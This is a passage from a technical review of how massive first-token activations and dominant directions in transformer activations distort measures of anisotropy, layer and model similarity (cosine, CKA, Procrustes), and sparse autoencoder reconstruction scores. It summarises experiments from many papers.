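where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof is short. The first token's own direction captures all of $M$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, and the strongest direction must capture at least as much.

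Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the activation vectors of all but the first have length 1, and there is no alignment ($\alpha=0$). If the first token's vector has length 10, one direction holds at least 50% of the total squared length. At length 100 the figure is 99%, and at length 1,000 it is 99.99%. Centring changes this little, because when one token in 100 has the huge value, subtracting the mean removes only 1% of its contribution. The same direction therefore becomes PC1.

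The theorem also limits what we can infer from the measurements. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.9 between layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in an entropy that falls to 0 when all the activations lie along one direction. Most of that correlation is arithmetic, since the entropy is computed from a matrix that includes the first token. Because $M$ is so much larger than $R$, a $p_1$ near 1 is compatible with almost any arrangement of the other 99 tokens, even one where they all point in different directions.

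In a more informative experiment, they deleted only what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B writes at the first token. That token's activation vector is normally at least 100 times as long as the others, but after the deletion it was at most twice as long, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the value in several stages, so they had to delete the output of several blocks to remove it completely. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because all the tokens' vectors start out long and the early layers shrink every one except the first.

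The two phenomena also peak at different depths. In GPT-2, the average cosine is highest in the last layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the first token's length rises sharply at layer 2 in the smallest GPT-2 and somewhere between layers 7 and 13 in the largest, then falls rapidly in the final layers. This fits with *The Shape of Learning*, which finds that PC1's share of the variance is highest in the middle layers of models that generate text. The layers that look most concerning may therefore depend on whether someone checks the average cosine or PC1.

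### How an early layer writes the value

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in seven Llama and Qwen models. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block takes as input a normalised copy of the residual stream, in which every vector has length $\sqrt d$.

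The process starts in the attention blocks. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention's weighted average then covers just one token, so the block applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction $s$.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. The block computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. (One of the two also passes through a nonlinear function, but for these tokens that function changes almost nothing.) In a handful of coordinates the result is approximately

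$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant for coordinate $k$. Since $\tilde h$ has a fixed length, only its direction matters. An input with a cosine of 0.9 to $s$ produces 81 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.1. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same $s$, which is why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

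In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer writes the huge value into the residual stream. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the value stays there until layer 31 of 32, where another feed-forward block adds roughly the same value with the opposite sign. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report instead that, by the end of the models they studied, the imbalance shrinks from a factor of more than 1,000 to less than 10, mostly because the other tokens' activations grow. By the calculation above, a remaining factor of just under 10 could still put nearly half the total squared length of a 100-token text's activations along one direction.

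Sun and colleagues put every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced the spike. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that had received little training. The same tokens rarely spiked later in a text, but full stops and newlines can, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so are nearly as isolated as a first token. Tokens that have spiked point in almost the same direction. In Llama 2 7B, the cosines between them approach 1.

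Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard Llama design) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Feed-forward blocks reduced to a single linear map | 688 | 12.5 |
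| Feed-forward blocks replaced by more attention | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 10.1 |

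Large values still appeared without the usual feed-forward blocks, though they built up over many layers instead of in one step. So the squaring mechanism explains how a standard model produces its spike, but models can produce a smaller one without it. The normalisation scheme and the attention gate had a much larger effect, with little or no increase in perplexity. These are the best causal experiments on the subject, but they concern the largest value in the model. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the average cosine between ordinary tokens also changed.

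### Rival accounts of the origin

The oldest explanation for shared directions is that training pushes the output vectors of rare words the same way. A language model predicts the next word by taking the dot product of its final activation $h$ with an output vector $w_l$ for each word $l$ in its vocabulary. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong word's vector is $p_l h$, where $p_l$ is the probability the model gave that word, so each step moves $w_l$ slightly in the direction $-h$. A common word is sometimes the right answer, and its vector is then pulled back. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) points out that a rare word is almost never the right answer, so the vectors of thousands of rare words drift together into a narrow cone.

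Gao, He and colleagues prove this for the extreme case of a word that never occurs. If some direction has a negative dot product with every final activation, the best vector for that word is infinitely long and can lie along that direction. Such a direction exists only if all the final activations are on one side of a plane through the origin, which also means that their mean is not zero. The proof therefore assumes that the activations already share a component, and derives the cone of word vectors from that assumption. They argue that normalisation layers make the assumption very likely to hold, but their evidence is about word vectors, mainly in a translation model that uses the same vectors for input and output. They also found that penalising the cosines between word vectors improved both language modelling and translation. This suggests that the cone is harmful, but doesn't test whether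 rare words caused it.

Godey and colleagues tested four types of model that read characters or bytes instead of words, and every one had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer. The models that both read and produced characters or bytes tended to have more of it. This suggests that rare words are not the only cause, but it is not quite decisive, because a byte vocabulary also has unused entries (some byte values never occur in valid text). Their results for speech and images are harder to explain by rare words. Every layer of every speech transformer they tried had an average cosine of at least 0.2, and most of the vision transformers had markedly anisotropic layers, while most convolutional vision networks were close to isotropic. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same jump at the first token and the same collapse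 into few directions at layer 11 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences.

Godey and colleagues suspect that self-attention causes the shared direction. They took a single transformer block with random, untrained weights, added a common vector to all its inputs, and varied the size of that vector. The outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, and a larger common vector made attention sharper, meaning that it concentrated on fewer tokens. In checkpoints saved during the training of a BERT model, attention sharpened as the average query and key vectors (the two sets whose dot products determine attention) gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions. Training may therefore favour a shared component because it makes sharp attention easier. The untrained block shows that the architecture preserves and slightly amplifies an offset, but the experimenters added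 that offset themselves, so the test doesn't show that the architecture creates one. The checkpoints come from one training run, in which many other things changed at the same time. The claim that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention is also hard to reconcile with two vision transformers in the same study. MiT had nearly isotropic activations, and the average cosine stayed low throughout ViT.

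Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, find that the large Pythia language models are isotropic, and that they become so because training adjusts their final normalisation layer. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, but it does not explain what makes other transformers anisotropic.

Machina and Mercer's result is compatible with the huge first-token values that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Pythia at sizes up to 12 billion parameters, because the two findings concern different layers. A model can have one direction that dominates its middle layers and still produce evenly spread vectors at the last layer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) counts Machina and Mercer's paper among studies of the last layer, and criticises this literature for mixing layers and measures without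 working out how they relate.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed word vectors across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent words stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Gradients during training were also more concentrated along the directions that dominate the activations than along control directions. This suggests that training reinforces a dominant direction once there is one, but it does not explain how the direction first arises.

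My reading of the debate would be that it has two answers because it has two subjects.

The retraining experiments explain much of why the first token has a massive activation. Nobody has run equivalent experiments on the offset that ordinary tokens share. Rare words, attention and normalisation may all contribute to that offset.

### Choices that change the measured size

Papers often give a single figure for a model's anisotropy, but the figure depends on several choices that they may not mention. The most obvious is the layer, since GPT-2's average cosine similarity ranges from about 0.6 to almost 1 across layers.

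Including the first token in the sample affects PC1 even more. In a model that reads from left to right, the first activation depends only on the first token. If every text opens with the same start marker, that activation is always identical, so a tool can reproduce it perfectly without using any information from the text. If the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, its direction holds at least 99% of the total squared length in a text of 100 tokens, but this minimum falls to 71% in a text of 4,096. Leaving out the first position is a sensible precaution, although spikes at full stops and newlines may remain.

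Experiments on single words are especially prone to inflated similarity scores. If a researcher feeds words to a model one at a time, without a start marker, every word is in first position. Nearly all of them will produce activation spikes, and in the middle layers the cosine similarities between their activations will be close to 1 whatever the words mean.

The choice of corpus seems to matter little for the first-token spike, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in similar form on four kinds of text. It may matter more for the average cosine. Ethayarajh, for instance, left out words that occurred in fewer than five contexts, which excluded many of the rare words central to one theory of how shared directions arise.

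Normalisation can hide a massive activation. In a 100-token text whose first token holds 99% of the total squared length, rescaling every activation to the same length reduces that token's share to 1%. This rescaling leaves all cosines unchanged, so a researcher could measure the same average cosine before and after it but find a completely different PC1. Normalisation layers in real models usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which changes the cosines.

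Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) give a good example of stating such choices in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They compared activations at neighbouring layers of Pythia models over 10 million tokens, and subtracted each layer's mean before taking cosines. They said they did this because activations get longer with depth. Cosine already ignores length, so the subtraction matters more because it removes the offset that would otherwise make neighbouring layers look alike.

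Two models of the same design can still differ because of how they were trained. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens reduced the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' standard model from 3,818 to 1,848, while dropping weight decay more than tripled it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* finds that lower weight decay substantially reduces effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors uses, and that larger batches raise it. A baseline from another model is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the model, layer and tokens under study.

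## Similarity between words, layers and models, recomputed and compared with chance

Many claims about what language models represent are based on raw cosines between word vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel examined how many coordinates those cosines depend on. They ran Wikipedia articles through four transformers: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet, which learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. At each layer, they took 500,000 random pairs of tokens and calculated each coordinate's share of the average cosine by dividing its average contribution by that cosine.

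### Word similarity without the rogue dimensions

In XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% of the average cosine in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11, compared with the 0.13% that each of the 768 coordinates would supply if all contributed equally. The top coordinate in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the mean of all the others is about −0.08. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

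The table also gives their deletion test results. Here r² is the squared correlation between the original cosines and those recomputed without the top coordinates. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is included for comparison.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
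| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 5 | 0.177 | 70.0% | 0.903 | 0.896 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changes which pairs look similar: the r² between similarities before and after is 0.046. A coordinate's share of the average cosine doesn't reliably predict how much removing it changes the similarities. In layer 5 of XLNet, one coordinate supplies 70% of the average, but it evidently varies little, because removing it largely preserves the ranking of pairs. GPT-2's layer 11 has three rogue dimensions of nearly equal size, and removing only the largest has little effect.

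Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing the three coordinates with the greatest variance lowered the r² for distances to 0.002. (The paper's tables need some care. The figures for removing five coordinates repeat those for three in every transformer layer, and the distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet repeat the cosine figures, so some of them are probably copying errors.)

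The rogue dimensions respond mostly to position and punctuation, especially the first token and full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. These dimensions had distorted conclusions about meaning. Under Ethayarajh's method, two occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's later layers appeared hardly more similar than two random words. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the top five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in every layer of every model.

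Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine affect a model's predictions far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. The model's reliance on these coordinates therefore doesn't justify giving them so much weight in a similarity score. The researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than an ordinary coordinate does.

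The best evidence that standardising recovers something real is that it brings cosines closer to human similarity ratings. Timkey and van Schijndel used four sets of ratings, covering 4,577 pairs of words, and represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer; the exceptions were early layers in BERT. After standardising, cosines from the final layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, and sometimes better, although earlier studies had concluded that the final layers lose word meaning as they specialise in prediction.

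Subtracting the mean was enough in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates varied so much that they still determined the ranking. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components also failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. These results cover only the general meaning of isolated words, not how well a standardised cosine captures the information an activation holds about its context.

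### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Layers of one model resemble each other even without any rogue dimension. In the notation of *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024), the residual stream's update is

$$H^{(\ell+1)}=H^{(\ell)}+f_{\theta^{(\ell)}}(H^{(\ell)})$$

so the next layer's activation includes a full copy of the current one. Suppose a layer's output is perpendicular to the stream and $\rho$ times as long. The cosine between the two activations is then

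$$\cos(h^{(\ell)},h^{(\ell+1)})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

At $\rho=0.1$ this is 0.995, whatever the layer computes. A layer that wrote random noise of that length would get the same score.

Centring doesn't remove the similarity between neighbouring layers that comes from copying the residual stream forward, because the copy includes everything specific to the input. A mismatched-pair control doesn't reveal it either, since another input's activation would be a worse match. The appropriate baseline is a predictor that copies the current layer unchanged. Lawson and colleagues found that centred cosines between neighbouring layers were higher in larger Pythia models, which would be expected if each layer of a larger model makes a smaller relative change to the stream.

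Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a linear map can turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. They centred each layer's activations, scaled the whole matrix to length 1, and computed

$$\text{linearity}=1-\min_A\|\tilde XA-\tilde Y\|_F^2$$

The score was about 0.99 in models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM. A layer can score this high even if its own output is far from linear, because $A$ can copy the stream. If the layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, copying alone (with the best scaling) gives $1/(1+0.01)\approx0.99$. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layer outputs are short compared with the stream. When they subtracted the previous layer and measured how linear the remaining change was, the score fell markedly.

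The squared error in this score also gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. If the first tokens' massive activations hold 99% of the variance, a map that reproduces only those tokens scores 0.99. A least-squares map also fits better when there are fewer tokens. Even with unrelated vectors of $d$ coordinates, it explains about $d/n$ of the variance in a sample of $n$ tokens.

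Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained models of 150 and 650 million parameters with an extra penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers towards 1. The layers became less linear, and the larger model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for the smaller differences between layers with more nonlinear processing. Whatever the reason, a higher cosine between layers doesn't imply that their processing is simpler.

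### How CKA weights directions

Comparisons between models often rely on CKA, the measure from Kornblith and colleagues, which subtracts the mean but doesn't treat the remaining directions equally. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write it as a sum over principal components:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

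Here $\lambda_X^i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $u_X^i$ is the vector of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. The formula multiplies the variances together, so a component with ten times the variance of another can contribute up to a hundred times as much.

Suppose PC1 holds half the variance in each of two models, and 100 other directions share the rest equally. If the models agree perfectly on PC1 and have nothing else in common, their CKA is $0.25/0.2525\approx0.99$. PC1 dominates FVE less, because FVE weights directions in proportion to their variance. A tool that recovered only PC1 here would have an FVE of 0.5.

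Massive activations should produce an extreme case. If PC1 in each of two language models separates the first token from all the others, the two models have nearly the same $u^1$, and a token-by-token comparison will give a CKA close to 1 even if the models' activations have nothing else in common.

Nguyen and colleagues studied the equivalent in image classifiers. In very wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers can have a CKA close to 1 with each other, which appears as a bright block on a chart of all layer pairs. They traced the block to a few images with very large activations. In one network, these images all had blue backgrounds, and a plain blue picture produced even larger activations than the photographs. Leaving out the 10% of images furthest along PC1 removed the block in all three networks they tried, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough. *Do Wide and Deep Networks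 Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had already shown that deleting PC1 nearly eliminates the block, and that each layer in the block still computes a nonlinear function of its input.

The dominant images differed between networks that started from different random weights. A second network of the same design responded to white backgrounds instead of blue ones. PC1 therefore made layers within one network look alike but made the two networks look different. A dominant direction can raise or lower CKA, depending on whether both sets of activations share it.

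Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how far a few points can lower the score. Take a set of $n$ activations, copy it, and move one vector in the copy further and further away. If that vector's original length was typical, the CKA between the set and its copy approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

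where PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the original activations use. It equals $d$ if all $d$ directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. With 10,000 activations and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 of the vectors are identical.

They also retrained an image classifier to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make the first and last layers look similar, or make all the layers look different, and accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point (from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%). In one altered network, the retraining had moved part of a single class far from everything else, much as the theorem suggests. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular CKA, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit the measure. Their results are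 more a warning against inferring function from CKA alone.

Two datasets can also score as highly similar when one lacks information that the other contains. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The optimised noise reached a CKA near 1 with the recordings even when a classifier could not identify the monkey's current task as accurately from the noise as from the recordings. The noise acquired the high-variance components first, and the order barely changed when Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers of matching variance.

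They also derive that when noise replaces a single component $k$, CKA falls to about $\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, while a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, falls to about $\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i/\sum_i\lambda_i$. In the example where PC1 holds half the variance, replacing PC1 lowers CKA to 0.01 and Bures similarity to 0.5. Replacing one of the hundred small directions lowers CKA by about 0.0001 and Bures similarity by 0.005. Procrustes measures, which rotate one set of activations onto the other and check the fit, are closely related to Bures similarity and also captured the smaller components earlier. In the dataset where Cloos and colleagues optimised both CKA and the Procrustes score at once, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could vary widely when CKA was high.

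Optimised noise shows only what scores are possible, so evidence from a trained language model matters more. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random weights. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, by which point a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). A Procrustes measure detected it at about 85%, when accuracy had dropped to 70%. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that keeping only the top 300 components still gave a CKA with the original activations of 0.972 in vision models and 0.993 in language models.

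### Shuffled inputs and untrained networks

Even activations with no relationship at all can have a high CKA. When activations have many more coordinates than there are inputs, any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each model's table of dot products then has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the tables look alike whatever the models compute. If one shuffles which input goes with which activation in one model, the average linear CKA over all possible shuffles works out to

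$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

with both participation ratios computed on the sample. For independent random vectors this is about $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.80.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use such shuffles to recalibrate published results. Their floor $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, where Dingeto's rescaling of cosines uses the average, and they report

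$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

In tests on synthetic noise, each with 200 shuffles, raw scores rose with width while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. The method still detected a real shared signal when the researchers added one.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Depth inflates this score too, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't fix this. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all the layers, take the best match again, and repeat this to estimate how high the best match gets by chance.

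Gröger and colleagues then examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a Procrustes measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

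Mutual nearest neighbours, a different measure, finds each input's ten closest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models share. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Chance overlap is $10/1{,}023$, about 1%, and doesn't depend on the models' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. Because a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, I would describe the evidence for global convergence as much weaker but not gone.

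Neighbour counts don't remove dominant directions, though, because neighbours depend on distances. Timkey and van Schijndel's results for GPT-2 show that three coordinates can determine nearly all the variation in distance. This comparison also represents each text by averaging over its tokens, which may cause another problem. If the average includes a first token with a massive activation, that token contributes a huge fixed vector divided by the number of tokens. Unless the preprocessing clips such values, text length could then account for most of the variance and make linear CKA with an image model low for a reason unrelated to what either model has learned.

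In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) combined shuffling with other controls. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and computed how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each a list of non-negative weights, one per photograph. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine with its best one-to-one matches in the other models.

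The cosine between two lists of non-negative numbers is never below zero and is usually well above it, so the raw score has a floor. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the photographs, and the calibrated scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on the same model agreed at a median of only 0.84, so 0.54 is about 64% of the practical maximum. Random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored near the floor.

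The pixel and untrained-network controls test how much of the similarity between two models could come from the photographs they were both given. Two photographs of white dogs on grass have similar pixels before any model processes them, and untrained networks can pass on some of that similarity. Shuffling cannot test for this because it destroys that similarity along with everything else. Davari and colleagues found that the early layers of a trained image classifier had a fairly high CKA with those of an untrained one, although the visual patterns that the two networks responded to looked completely different. In such layers, training may contribute little to a score, even one well above the shuffled baseline. This is unlikely to explain Mahner and colleagues' universal dimensions, which come from the layer just before the output, because their pixel and untrained-network controls scored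 low.

### When the dominant direction is what two models share

One can reasonably object that a model makes its strongest distinctions along the directions with the most variance. Two models that make the same strong distinctions are similar in an important respect, and a measure that weighted every direction equally would obscure this with noise. Kornblith and colleagues also argue mathematically against equal weighting. When there are at least as many coordinates as inputs, whitening, which gives directions equal weight, usually makes all the inputs equally far apart, so any two models get a perfect score.

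Ding and colleagues' experiments support the objection too. They tested a measure based on canonical correlation, which depends much less on variance than CKA does. It responded to deleted components earlier than CKA, when about 55% had been removed. But unlike CKA, it wrongly gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT models trained from different random starting weights than between layer 7 and any other layer within one of those models.

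The variance along a direction is still a poor guide to whether models share it. Nguyen and colleagues' networks had dominant directions that changed with the random starting weights. In Mahner and colleagues' vision models, a dimension's importance to its own model's similarity table was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how often it recurred in other models. Universal dimensions did have other support, since models with more of them better predicted both human similarity judgements and activity in the macaque visual cortex.

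A shuffled comparison can show that two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, beyond what their width and the number of layer pairs would produce, but not how many directions they agree on. In the example where two models share only a PC1 with half the variance, the participation ratio is about 4, so with 1,024 inputs the average shuffled CKA is 0.004. The actual score is 0.99, and calibration barely lowers it. Recomputing the score after deleting PC1 from both models would bring it close to zero, so a researcher who wants to claim broad agreement should report the recomputed score too.

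The choice of shuffle matters for the same reason. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees don't hold when the inputs fall into groups, and that such data need shuffles that preserve the groups. For token-by-token comparisons of language models, this means swapping tokens only with others at the same position. This keeps first tokens first, so a CKA that comes entirely from their massive activations is as high after shuffling as before. Mahner and colleagues' photographs include 12 of each kind of object, and the more universal dimensions tended to follow those categories closely (a correlation of 0.63). Shuffling only among photographs of the same kind of object would show whether the models also share finer distinctions, such as which of the 12 dogs look alike.

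## Sparse autoencoder scores recomputed without the dominant direction

The usual reconstruction score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already corrects for the mean activation, because it divides the SAE's error by the error from always predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues used this score for the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They also rescaled each activation to length 1 before training.

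The division does not correct for PC1, which still counts in proportion to its share of the variance. Rescaling reduces that share in models with massive activations, but researchers can skip it and still report the same kind of score.

A score based on the model's predictions has a similar weakness. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and compare this with the effect of replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues point out that zeros in the residual stream harm predictions so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score highly. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. With the same reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

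### Variance explained outside PC1

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from a Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and used at most 64 features per token. They subtracted the mean but kept every activation's original length. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, so they also calculated FVU on the content variance alone. The table shows results on new text for nine of the models and compares the dominance factor predicted from PC1's share with the measured ratio of content FVU to total FVU.

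| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Predicted factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 893 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
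| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen have the best usual score of the nine but the worst score outside PC1, where they leave a third of the variance unexplained. The last two columns match closely because PC1 contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. The SAEs still capture much of the variance outside PC1. Replacing them with the next 64 principal components after PC1 would leave between 34% and 74% of that variance unexplained.

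An SAE can score well on the usual measure even when it is almost completely inactive. In a failed experiment, a change to the loss left the SAEs from ten GPT-2 training runs using a median of 0.05 features per token. Their median total FVU was 0.046, so by the usual measure they explained 95.4% of the variance, but their median content FVU was 1.004, slightly worse than returning the average activation.

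PC1 is less of a problem when researchers compare SAEs on the same activations. If two SAEs both reproduce PC1 almost exactly, each one's total FVU is its content FVU multiplied by the same small number, $1-w_1$, so their order stays the same. The order can change in comparisons between models, layers or texts, because $w_1$ differs. Delisle and Tan scored one publicly released SAE for Pythia 160M on texts of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049. Outside PC1, it did slightly better on the long texts, leaving 17.8% of the variance unexplained instead of 19.4%. Longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens, and PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, fell from 88% to 33%.

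The explained variance changed more in DINOv2, a vision model that also has massive activations. SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance in the standard model, but only 57% in a version trained with registers, which are spare tokens that absorb the massive activations. PC1's share dropped from 96% to 4% with registers. The content variance left unexplained changed much less, from 34% to 44%.

Leaving out the first position is the obvious remedy, and it is enough in some models. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but PC1 still held 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 92% in Pythia 1.4B. Even in Llama, the remedy depends on the start marker that normally opens every text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the marker, PC1 held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position. Anyone who excludes first tokens therefore needs to measure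 PC1's share again afterwards.

### Why each training run splits PC1 differently

The same direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. If SAE features are real parts of the model, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points (seeds) should find largely the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan use the same kind of comparison, and count a feature as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other run. This threshold is demanding, because a random direction's best match among the 3,072 features of their GPT-2 SAEs would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13.

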